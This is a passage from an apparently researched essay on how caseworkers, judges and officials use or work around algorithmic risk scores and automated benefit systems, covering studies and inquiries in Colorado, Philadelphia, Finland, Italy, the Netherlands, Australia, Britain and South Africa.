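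A bail judge may consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentencing judge may also consider how much the person is to blame. Suppose a nineteen-year-old has a high risk score, partly because young people reoffend more often, and the judge gives a short sentence because the young are less responsible for what they do. If the nineteen-year-old reoffends, a study of public safety will count the override as a failure, though the judge could reasonably reply that the sentence was just. Anyone who uses such a result to argue for less discretion must first decide whether the judges' other aims were legitimate. Leniency towards young people might be, unlike leniency towards people who resemble the judge.

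### A randomised trial in child protection

The best recent evidence comes from a randomized trial at the child protection agency of a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a computer randomly decided whether the team could see each family's risk scores. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years. Using it was voluntary, and teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

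Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records. This deals with much of the selective-labels problem, because an injured child appears in hospital records whether or not a social worker has visited. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm. In the latest version of the paper, from February 2026, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, a small difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per hundred children, but this estimate narrowly missed significance. The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. The statistical evidence for this last result is stronger, though the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

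The teams achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children in the chosen families, up from 6%. The children whom the teams chose not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

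The tool summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, because the state's servers did not hold the text of the calls. Staff knew about this omission. Judging by their notes, they seem to have spent more of the discussion on what had changed in the family, with the history already summarised.

Like the St. Louis caseworkers, the Colorado teams received no explicit recommendation that they could override. An analyst who treated every high score as advice to investigate would have found that the tool hardly affected how closely staff followed this advice, and might have judged the tool a failure even though the children did better.

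No group in the trial left decisions to the algorithm alone, because the law requires investigation of some allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated whether the algorithm would have done even better on its own, although nobody knows how a child would have fared under the opposite decision. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that a child whom staff had investigated, but whom the algorithm would not have selected, would have been no worse off without the investigation. Even so, the teams with the tool came out slightly ahead of the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The abstract's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore more confident than this result allows.

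The argument from fairness is somewhat better. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff investigated without the tool, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. But giving staff the tool also seems to have reduced a racial disparity in their decisions. Staff without it investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while the rates were similar among staff who had it. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so this finding needs repeating elsewhere.

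Earlier drafts about the trial reported two results that have since been corrected. One draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between groups of children, but that finding rested on a software error. The reductions remain large in the latest version but could be due to chance. Another draft showed that staff investigated high-scoring children slightly less often when they had the tool. That result came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

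### Averages, individuals and unprecedented cases

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, and most of the judges did worse. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills compared staff who had an algorithm with staff who did not, and the algorithm helped. These are different comparisons, so both findings can be true of the same office. The research published in 2025 and 2026 therefore strengthens the case for giving officials a good score more than the case for letting them make the final decision.

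This evidence weakens the view that human involvement is useless, at least in child protection. Staff in Allegheny County and Colorado knew what the caller had just reported, which was important information that the score left out. The bail judges also had extra information, but most of them used it badly. The Colorado teams had to reach unanimous decisions, so a social worker who relied on a stereotype had to persuade colleagues. That may have helped, though the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

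An average can also mislead a manager about what to do. The bail judges' average result favours automating the city's release decisions, but doing so would lose the judgement of the 10% who improve on the software, and whatever the other judges might learn from them. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training judges to ask whether a defendant can afford bail might keep some of the benefit, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

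This evidence is of little use for judging how people handle gaps. The Allegheny fault was a calculation error, and researchers could identify it because the formula had a correct answer. The bail estimates depend on large numbers of comparable defendants, so a case unlike any other barely affects them, and a judge could handle every such case superbly and still belong to the 90%.

The Colorado trial comes closer, because nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases. But these were hard cases of a familiar kind. One sign of complexity was a question mark or a word such as "unclear" in the team's notes, and 52% of the children had notes like this. All the tools in these studies were also scoring systems, so the results may not carry over to a language model that can read the allegation itself and argue for a conclusion.

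An agency's database is a poor place to look for cases that its categories don't cover, because staff have to fit each person into one of them. When a Polish counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a man without an address, the man's record looked like that of anyone else who faced strong competition for jobs. A researcher with only the data would have counted him as an ordinary case in which the counsellor accepted the software's classification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska learned what the tick meant by interviewing the counsellors.

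## Watching and asking frontline workers: judgement, workarounds and improvised help

Interviews depend on what staff remember and are willing to admit. Recordings of staff at work are better evidence, but agencies rarely allow them. One exception is Douglas County, Colorado, which filmed its child welfare teams as they decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses the transcripts.

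### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

The county was testing a new risk score in a randomised trial, separate from the Colorado trial that Grimon and Mills analysed. It filmed 52 meetings, but only 41 recordings saved properly. These cover 207 reports, some of which went to teams that could see the score and the rest to teams that could not.

The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The software used 460 items from past child welfare and public benefit records, but not the contents of the new report.

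Each team first went through the family's history, then read the new report and discussed what to do. It opened the score only after this discussion, and had to take it into account in the final decision. A report took about 12 minutes on average, though one took 40. Most reports were ambiguous. For example, callers left out important details, or the parents were divorcing and it was hard to know whether to believe what one of them said.

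When the score matched the team's view, the team noted the match and went on to the next report, and nobody in the transcripts questioned the score. This resembles selective adherence, except that the workers' prior belief came from a file they had just read. The transcripts can't show whether stereotypes influenced how they read that file.

Scores in the middle of the range had almost no influence. One team could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation and opened the score, but it was an 8 and did not help them. A worker in another meeting said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The teams could not put off deciding whether to investigate or close each report. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate for every score, so staff could have agreed on a rate above which they would investigate, but nobody in the transcripts suggested this.

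When the score contradicted them, workers usually explained why the software was wrong and kept their decision. They thought it gave too much weight to the past, which made families with long records look dangerous and families without records look safe. They suspected it also gave too much weight to alcohol. Sometimes they pointed to facts the software did not have, such as that a social worker was already visiting the family. One team closed a report that a boy was being neglected, despite a score of 19. A worker argued that the boy did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school.

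Some of these explanations were sound, because the software did leave out the new report. Others were mistaken, and some that sounded like professional judgement about a family were guesses about the software. The workers had the parents' court records in front of them and tended to assume that the software used these too, but it didn't. One worker thought a score was probably low because the family's history contained only a single drink-driving charge, which the software would not have counted. The workers had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

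Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and in both the score led workers to look again at facts they already had. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reminded the others that nobody had been able to rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a worker no longer felt comfortable closing it. The team messaged the colleagues who had the open case about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation.

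The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more investigations and found no significant link (p = 0.72). But the sample was small, and the published figures are compatible with odds of investigation about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even without a link, the score could have been useful, since the teams that Grimon and Mills studied seem to have chosen better with a score without investigating high-scoring children more often. Staff responded more directly in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the standard case records. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found that access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest risk.

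The order of work in Douglas County may explain part of the difference. Teams there open the score last, which protects them from following it blindly. But by then they have already discussed the case and reached a conclusion, and people are often reluctant to change their minds.

Earlier research on police and courts had described staff who put off using such tools or discouraged others from using them. Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance of this kind. The workers opened the score as instructed and sometimes made a game of guessing it. One worker guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8." The researchers suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke resistance, or that caseworkers, who change jobs often, are in a weaker position than judges. A simpler explanation is that workers had little reason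 to resist a score they did not have to follow. They also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful to follow procedure.

### Feeling constrained and acting differently

The Dutch food inspectors whom de Boer and Raaphorst surveyed had less freedom. An inspector entered observations into a system called INSPECT, which produced a verdict that could include a fine. The inspector needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

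Inspectors who used INSPECT felt more constrained and were stricter than non-users, but the feeling did not explain the strictness. Only 82 of the 549 inspectors used the system, so the evidence is weaker than the total sample size suggests. The survey measured perceived discretion with one statement, which was about the agency's intervention policy rather than the software. It described working with the policy as "like a harness in which I cannot easily move". The difference between users and non-users on this measure missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069), while the difference in strictness narrowly met it (p = 0.044).

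De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the system may have steered inspectors directly. An inspector who has to fill in a field for each rule will probably think more about rules, whether or not the work feels restrictive. If so, an agency that asks its staff whether they still feel free will learn little about whether the software has changed their decisions. But the survey compared users with non-users at a single point in time, so the users may have been stricter to begin with. The minister stopped INSPECT's development in April 2019, a few months after the survey, because of its cost and poor management.

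### Discretion on paper in Finland

Finnish law requires officials to use judgement when they cut social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people whose other income is too low. Until February 2026, an official could cut the payment by up to 20% if someone refused work or training without a valid reason, or by up to 40% for repeated refusals. The cut must leave enough for a dignified life, must not be otherwise unreasonable, and can last at most two months at a time.

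In 2017 the government moved this benefit from municipal welfare offices to Kela, the national insurance institution, which relies heavily on online applications. Staff process even paper applications without meeting the applicant. Tuomola and Saikkonen (2026), in *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, examined how Kela told staff to make the judgement the law requires. They compared three government bills and six versions of Kela's guidelines from 2017 to 2023, and separated instructions that prescribed one course of action from those that left room for interpretation. They did not interview or observe any staff.

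The guidelines changed direction several times. The 2018 version stated that the system would copy a reduced amount into later decisions by default, which was hard to reconcile with the two-month limit. The 2021 version called for "especially careful overall consideration" in every case. The August 2023 version required discretion even more explicitly, but it dropped the instructions about cuts smaller than the maximum. It also required applicants to give their side in writing, whereas before they could do so by telephone.

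In practice Kela has applied the cuts as flat rates, and the number of cuts rose sharply in 2023. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that the discretion Finnish officials have "may remain largely symbolic". That is plausible, but documents can't show whether it is true. We would expect flat rates if officials never asked whether a cut was reasonable, but the figures could be the same if they did ask and usually decided that it was.

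The documents are better evidence about what officials could know. Kela had no access to municipal social services records, so officials judging whether a cut would endanger someone relied largely on what that person had written. A 2022 reform required officials to consult social services before a 40% cut, though Kela kept the final decision. Telling officials to consider the circumstances of the woman who came at two o'clock instead of nine would be of little use if her visit appeared only in another agency's files.

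### Before the score and around the form

Philadelphia leaves less room for judgement after scoring than Douglas County did. The city has too few places in supportive housing, which combines a rent subsidy with help such as medical treatment and case management. Staff ask homeless people yes-or-no questions, software turns the answers into a vulnerability score, and the system matches the highest scorers to vacant places.

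Pelle Tracey, a former social worker, spent hundreds of hours at a soup kitchen and outreach centre in the city between 2022 and 2024, and interviewed 75 workers, volunteers and people with experience of homelessness. The fieldwork was for a doctoral dissertation, which also produced *Intermediation*, a 2024 paper with Patricia Garcia on how frontline workers put such systems into practice. *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* (Soonavala and Tracey, 2025) is a policy memo based on that paper.

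Tracey described the system's weaknesses in The Philadelphia Citizen's *Housing for the Homeless Shouldn't Be a Competition*. Someone with mild problems in several areas can score much higher than someone with one or two very serious ones. Applicants may also need to prove how long they have been homeless. A city database records shelter stays, but not all shelters take part, and people who sleep outside depend on regular contact with outreach workers. An outreach worker who goes back to look for someone can therefore improve that person's chances without changing the score.

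Workers in Douglas County could disregard the software's result, so they used their judgement after seeing it. Where the match is mechanical, as in Philadelphia, staff have to use their judgement earlier, while gathering the facts. The Polish counsellors who chose their answers with a particular profile in mind had also learned to use their judgement at this earlier stage.

Italian officials described a third possibility, avoiding the digital procedure altogether. Paraciani and Rizza (2024), in *Digital and analogical discretion*, reanalysed interviews from two earlier projects, one with 15 labour inspectors, who deal with workers' complaints about employers, and the other with 12 caseworkers in care for the elderly. Both services had introduced online forms. The inspectors' form was well established when they were interviewed in 2019, while the caseworkers' form was an emergency measure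 from the pandemic. Paraciani and Rizza call it "digital discretion" when an official exercises judgement through the digital tool, and "analogical discretion" when the tool plays no part.

One inspector was supposed to tell people at the counter that they could complain online, but accepted their complaints "the old-fashioned way". A caseworker counted telephone calls from elderly carers as formal requests, which the rules did not permit, and sometimes entered them online later. Another inspector took a worker into the office and filled in the form with him, after he had come for the third time outside counter hours and said his Italian was too poor for it.

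Most of the interviews contained some departure from the rules, in which staff mostly worked without the digital tool. Paraciani and Rizza classify these departures as discretion "out of the law", but the label is too strong for the inspector at the counter, who broke only an office rule that a manager could change without asking parliament. The help was also modest, since it got people's cases into the system but did not decide whether they won. Officials talking to researchers may also recall people they helped more easily than people they sent away.

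### Forms of improvised help and who can authorise them

The simplest way to improvise is to choose how to enter a fact. Officials usually have authority to interpret what people tell them. The woman's clerk could legitimately book a new appointment for two o'clock and mark it as kept, but nobody can authorise the clerk to record that she arrived at nine. Either entry would save her payment. This kind of help works reliably because the software calculates from whatever the clerk enters, but, as in Poland, the agency's data do not show that the clerk helped.

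Where deadlines allow, staff can also delay a step, for instance by leaving a file untouched until the claimant finds a missing letter. This helps claimants who are still being paid while they wait for a decision, but hurts those whose payments have already stopped.

Frontline workers can solve many problems with a telephone call. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025), an ethnography of Toronto's homelessness system, describes staff who call colleagues to find shelter beds held in reserve. Staff normally need no special permission to call a colleague, though privacy law may limit what the two can tell each other. Finding a bed clearly helps the client, but it is less clear that it helps the city's homeless people as a group, because somebody else may have needed that bed more.

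Some agencies officially let staff work around the software. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes an American county that uses an algorithm to rank people for housing. A worker who believes the score understates someone's vulnerability can run an alternative assessment, which relies on the person's own answers. If that score seems wrong too, the worker can file a request for priority, though this is rare. The request leaves a record that someone can review.

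Paying by hand takes more authority, because someone with power over the budget has to agree. If the computer has stopped a payment and cannot restart it in time, an office may be able to pay the claimant from another account. This solves the immediate problem, but the software may still hold the original decision and act on it again the next month. Dutch child benefit staff had a similar difficulty with withdrawn decisions.

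In the most ambitious approach, the Dutch "breakthrough method" (*doorbraakmethode*), professionals first work out with a household what would solve its problems, and then look for the legal basis. Suppose a family is about to be evicted over rent arrears. Officials following the ordinary procedure might check one scheme after another and find that the family narrowly fails the conditions of each. Under the breakthrough method, they would start with a plan to keep the family housed, perhaps by paying off the arrears, and then look for a provision that allows it, such as a hardship clause.

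Starting with the solution does not give anyone new powers. The body responsible for the money must still approve the plan, and if no provision fits, the officials have to change the plan or break the law. People who badly want a justification may also find one for almost anything, so it would be sensible for someone outside the case to check the legal reasoning before the agency pays. Success stories are weak evidence for the method, because a family that keeps its home might have kept it anyway, and officials may choose households they expect to do well. A fair test would compare similar households under the two procedures.

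### Who gains and who loses

The person who gets improvised help usually gains something definite, such as a complaint on file or a bed for the night, but the people who lose out are harder to see. The worker who spoke poor Italian got help on his third visit, and someone who spoke it equally badly but gave up after the first got none. Nothing suggests that the inspector meant to favour anyone, but such help tends to go to people who are persistent, likeable or lucky in whom they meet.

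Favouritism can become routine where places are scarce. Before Philadelphia centralised its system, homeless people applied separately to various non-profit organisations. Tracey reports that these organisations are now less able to reserve places for clients they already work with. A city administrator called the new system "immensely more supportive and fair". Administrators are likely to praise their own system, but this change does help people who had no organisation already working with them.

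Uniform procedures can also create inequalities, though. In Philadelphia, two people who have been homeless for equally long may have unequal chances because only one stayed in shelters that report to the database. In Finland, according to research that Tuomola and Saikkonen cite, cuts to social assistance became much more common after centralisation than under the municipalities. Applying a harsher rule to everyone is more equal, but few people would call it an improvement if the cuts are unreasonable.

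Tracey's proposals combine the two approaches. The city could allocate some places by a better-tested score and others by length of homelessness or by lottery, so that people the questions miss still have a chance. Applicants and staff could also describe in their own words any difficulties the questions leave out. Tracey and Garcia (2024) argue more broadly in *After automation* that the harms these algorithms cause should be repaired.

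When workers quietly fix problems, they also hide mistakes in the rules. Paraciani and Rizza cite a study of Dutch welfare benefits by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that computerisation made the formal side of decisions more accurate but concealed the informal side. They also cite a study by Buffat in which a new document system gave managers far more information about cases, but the managers had little time to supervise and did not know what the work involved.

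Suppose an online form wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and one in twenty of those who stay rejected complains. If staff do nothing, the agency receives 50 complaints. If staff quietly get 600 of these people through, it receives only 20, and a manager may reasonably conclude that the form works fairly well. The 600 are better off, but the other 400 still go without help, and so will some of next year's 1,000, because nobody has a reason to correct the form.

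This is a stronger argument for recording workarounds than for forbidding them. If staff in this example noted each repair, the manager would see 600 problems in addition to the 20 complaints. But keeping records can also stop the help, as the Polish counsellors' reluctance to change profiles suggests. Staff are more likely to report workarounds honestly if they can make small, reversible repairs without permission and don't expect to be punished for them. Stricter approval makes sense when the help costs public money or takes a place from someone else. Helping somebody fill in a form does neither, and an Italian manager who knew how often inspectors did it could reopen the counter to everyone.

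## Official inquiries and court cases: what happened when software met a gap

When staff quietly correct bad decisions, the fault that caused them can stay hidden for years. Official investigators can obtain an agency's emails, drafts and legal advice, which researchers rarely see, so their reports often show who knew about a fault and what they did about it. One of the most detailed recent accounts concerns Australia's rule on missed appointments, in which Parliament changed "must" to "may" but the computer kept cancelling payments.

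### How a job seeker reached cancellation

Since 2018 Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for people on unemployment benefit who do not complete compulsory tasks, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, while a separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Most job seekers deal mainly with an employment provider, an outside organisation that the government pays to help them find work.

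The route to cancellation had four steps:

1. The provider recorded a demerit when it decided that someone had missed a task without a valid reason.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviewed the person to check whether the tasks were realistic. After five, Services Australia made its own assessment.
3. If Services Australia found the person capable of doing the tasks, the person entered the "Penalty Zone". The next failure without a reasonable excuse cost one week's payment, and the one after that cost two weeks' payment.
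4. A third failure in the Penalty Zone led to cancellation. The person received nothing for four weeks and had to apply again.

Four weeks' payment came to between about $1,430 and $1,670 for most people in 2025, and the benefit was already below the poverty line.

At the last step, an officer at Services Australia spoke to the job seeker and judged their excuse. If the officer rejected it, the software cancelled the payment. This was consistent with the old law, which left the officer nothing more to decide at that point.

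From April 2022 the law gave the officer a further choice, but both agencies confirmed to the Commonwealth Ombudsman that they had not changed their procedures. Because nobody had instructed officers to make this choice, adding a button to the screen would not have solved the problem by itself.

### Two teams that relied on each other

The department only wanted the law to support an existing practice, in which staff immediately restored a payment if they accepted an excuse soon after the cancellation. But the new wording gave officials a much wider power. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, they could spare someone a penalty whenever it was "not the appropriate response".

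The department's policy team gave the instructions for the amendment and assumed that the legal team knew how the automated system worked, while the legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. Each team knew something that would have alerted the other to the conflict. The department later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

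Services Australia nearly discovered the problem in April 2021, when it asked the department to explain the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later, and the department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view. The bill, which contained many other measures, went to Parliament a month after the meeting.

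The agencies' routine checks were unlikely to catch the mistake. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, the department's own description of what the software should do. Nobody had changed those rules, so software that broke the new law could still pass. Services Australia checked whether individual decisions had a basis in law, but its staff also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

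Parliament had also required the secretary of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules to ensure that the digital services treated job seekers fairly. More than three years later, the secretary had not done so. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

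### Ten months from warning to pause

Between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, the agencies made 985 unlawful decisions to cancel payments, affecting 964 people. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of the people using the employment service.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations in July. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the whole period, about 350 came after the first warning.

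The Ombudsman was not sure that the department should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but by March 2024 it knew enough to act. A pause might have let some people keep money that an official could lawfully have stopped, but carrying on meant that people below the poverty line could lose four weeks' income unlawfully. In the Ombudsman's view, the department chose to pass the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it.

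The secretary publicly announced the pause in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they failed again.

The department then reviewed all the cancellations. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the new discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation 651 times, and 604 people had received an average of about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. To challenge a refusal, some people had to find evidence about their circumstances from more than three years earlier. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim. The department's first letter did not tell people when it had cancelled their payment.

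In the department's favour, the compensation scheme it used pays for actual loss, and someone whose payment would have stopped anyway has arguably lost nothing. The Ombudsman replied that these people had still lost their income through an unlawful decision, which immediately affected whether they could afford basic necessities.

If the reviewers were right, about two-thirds of the cancellations would not have happened if an official had considered whether they were appropriate. This estimate is rough because the reviewers were working from old records that often contained little information about the person.

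### The human decisions that came first

All 964 people were dealing with a provider when they lost their payments. People who used only the government's online service could not receive financial penalties. The software therefore cancelled the payments of people whom providers had already reported several times. The Ombudsman's December 2025 report found that other officials often rejected the providers' conclusions.

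| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Whether 3,820 people could do the tasks in their job plans (July to September 2024) | 51% could not |
| Services Australia | 18,170 failures reported in the Penalty Zone (April 2022 to July 2024) | It rejected 27% |
| The department | Failures that moved people towards or into the Penalty Zone, or fast-tracked them to a review (July 2022 to July 2024) | It removed 17–19% |

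When Services Australia rejected a failure in the Penalty Zone, the reason was a medical condition in 21% of cases. In another 21%, the person had been confused about the requirement and had, for example, done the right thing at the wrong time or place. In 7% of cases, there had been no failure.

These figures do not all measure mistakes by providers. Of the people who could not do their tasks, about 60% had given Services Australia new information, and some may never have told the provider about an illness or a violent partner. Others may have told a provider who did not write it down. The figures also cover only decisions that somebody checked. Even so, they show that providers often failed to find out about valid reasons they could have accepted. This is strong evidence against assuming that a payment is safe because a person made the decision.

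Another person usually corrected the mistake. Services Australia rejected about 4,900 reported failures after its officers had spoken to the job seekers. But a job seeker's chances depended partly on how well they could explain themselves to a stranger, which influenced the outcome more than anything else in the cases the Ombudsman's staff examined. Job seekers in the Penalty Zone had to explain themselves after the system had automatically suspended their payments.

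The department was poorly placed to identify bad providers. When it had too little information to rate a provider on some measure, it gave a rating of "moderate", which normally meant the provider was meeting expectations.

The system also had programming errors, which were separate from the missing discretion. Two of them together kept 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long. The department's IT staff found the first in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until 2023, and the fix caused another error that affected 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound.

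### What resumed in October 2026

By March 2025 the department had paused several other penalties while it examined whether they were lawful. On 26 October 2026 it resumed using two powers. Officials can again cancel a suspended payment if the recipient does not meet a "reconnection requirement", such as attending a new appointment, within four weeks of being notified. They can also suspend the payment of someone who refuses a suitable job or does not start it.

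The power that Parliament changed from "must" to "may" covers repeated failures in the Penalty Zone. It remains paused, and the department expects to resume it in early 2027. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, said the government had committed to human involvement in key decisions and to proper use of discretion where the law requires it.

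The resumed power to cancel could affect far more people than the one still paused. Five welfare and legal organisations objected in the Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was bringing back. They added that automatic suspensions had continued throughout the pause. One of them, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people lost payments illegally. The Ombudsman's two reports made no finding on that estimate. The department did find in 2024 that its software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two days too few to reconnect.

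Duggan described the restart as a step towards lawful operation. The department must administer the penalties Parliament has enacted. It says it resumed these two only after changing its software and staff guidance, but nobody outside the department can yet tell whether the changes work.

### Robodebt: a yearly figure for a fortnightly rule

The Ombudsman's investigators had an earlier Australian failure in mind. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The scheme filled this gap by spreading the total evenly across the fortnights.

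Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would show $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight when she had correctly reported none. Unless she could produce old payslips or bank statements, she might receive a demand for money she did not owe.

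Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Frontline staff complained, and from 2017 some tribunal members ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The department responsible kept raising debts against other people and did not appeal against the rulings, so no higher court considered the question. The Royal Commission into the scheme found that the proposal officials sent to Cabinet had left out the need to change the law. Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme, but it was expected to save a lot of money, and they continued to defend it. The scheme ended after the government conceded a test case in November 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about $721 million.

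The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes the Royal Commission's finding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Before automation, staff had often asked employers for the missing details. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it, but automation made it possible to send hundreds of thousands of demands without those enquiries.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

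The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their paperwork later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. A family that could not document a few hundred euros could therefore owe more than €10,000. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

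Software contributed to this by giving applications a risk score, and officials examined the high-scoring ones by hand. For some years the score took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the country's data protection authority found to be discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. This made it hard for them to correct for the score's bias.

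But officials, not software, read the law as requiring a parent with a small shortfall to repay the whole benefit. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed with them. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. As in Australia, officials had discretion under the law but acted as if they had none.

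Officials also chose some targets without using a score. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Sandra Palmen, the authority's legal adviser, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the families. She had no power to make the payments, and the managers who could have acted set her memo aside. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, judges and Parliament itself. The officials who selected, examined and pursued these families were part of the failure, so full automation would not have prevented it.

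### Two paydays in one month

*Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020) concerned four working single mothers who were harmed by the way Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, handled their paydays. The benefit is calculated for monthly assessment periods that start on the same date each month. The women were paid monthly, close to the end of an assessment period. When payday fell on a weekend or a bank holiday, their employers paid them a day or two early, and the software counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

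This made parents' income uneven and could also reduce the total. Their benefit fell by 63p for every pound they earned above a monthly work allowance. Suppose a mother earns £1,000 a month and has a work allowance of £200. If she receives one wage in each of two months, her benefit falls by 63% of £800 each month, or £1,008 in total. If she receives both wages in the first month, it falls by 63% of £1,800, or £1,134, and the second month's allowance goes unused. She is £126 worse off for the same hours and pay.

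The women noticed the problem because their payments fluctuated, and they complained. Frontline staff could see what had happened but had no authority to move a wage into another month. The minister could have changed the regulations, but the department resisted, arguing that fixed dates suited an automated system and that an exception would be complicated and expensive.

The Court of Appeal accepted that the software was following the regulations correctly, but it ruled for the women. It held that the minister's refusal to make an exception for such a specific and predictable problem was irrational, which claimants very rarely manage to prove. From November 2020, new regulations allowed officials to move one of the two wages into a different period.

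The exception covered only people paid monthly. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled against a mother who was paid every four weeks and had also lost money because of the monthly periods. Going to court can fill a gap in the rules, but the next person may have to bring another case.

### South Africa's online grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. In April 2022, new regulations required everyone to apply online. They also provided that if a check of the applicant's bank account disagreed with government databases, the bank check prevailed.

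The bank check could show that money had arrived but not what it was for. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any deposit might count as income, including a loan or money received on someone else's behalf. An applicant whose neighbour sent them R700 to buy medicine would exceed the monthly income limit of R624.

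The applicant knew why the money had arrived but had no effective way to tell anyone. The regulations did not let people submit new evidence when they appealed, so an appeal could only reconsider the information the system already had. The High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), records the state's concession that this procedure was too narrow. The two organisations that brought the case later told the appeal court that the state had rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). They took this as a sign of systemic failure. At the least, a high rejection rate does not show that the first decisions were right when people cannot add evidence.

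The number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so about 69% succeeded in both months. On these figures, most of the drop came from people not applying rather than from a higher rejection rate. Some may have been unable to use the website, while others may have known they no longer qualified. A court settlement later raised the limit to R624.

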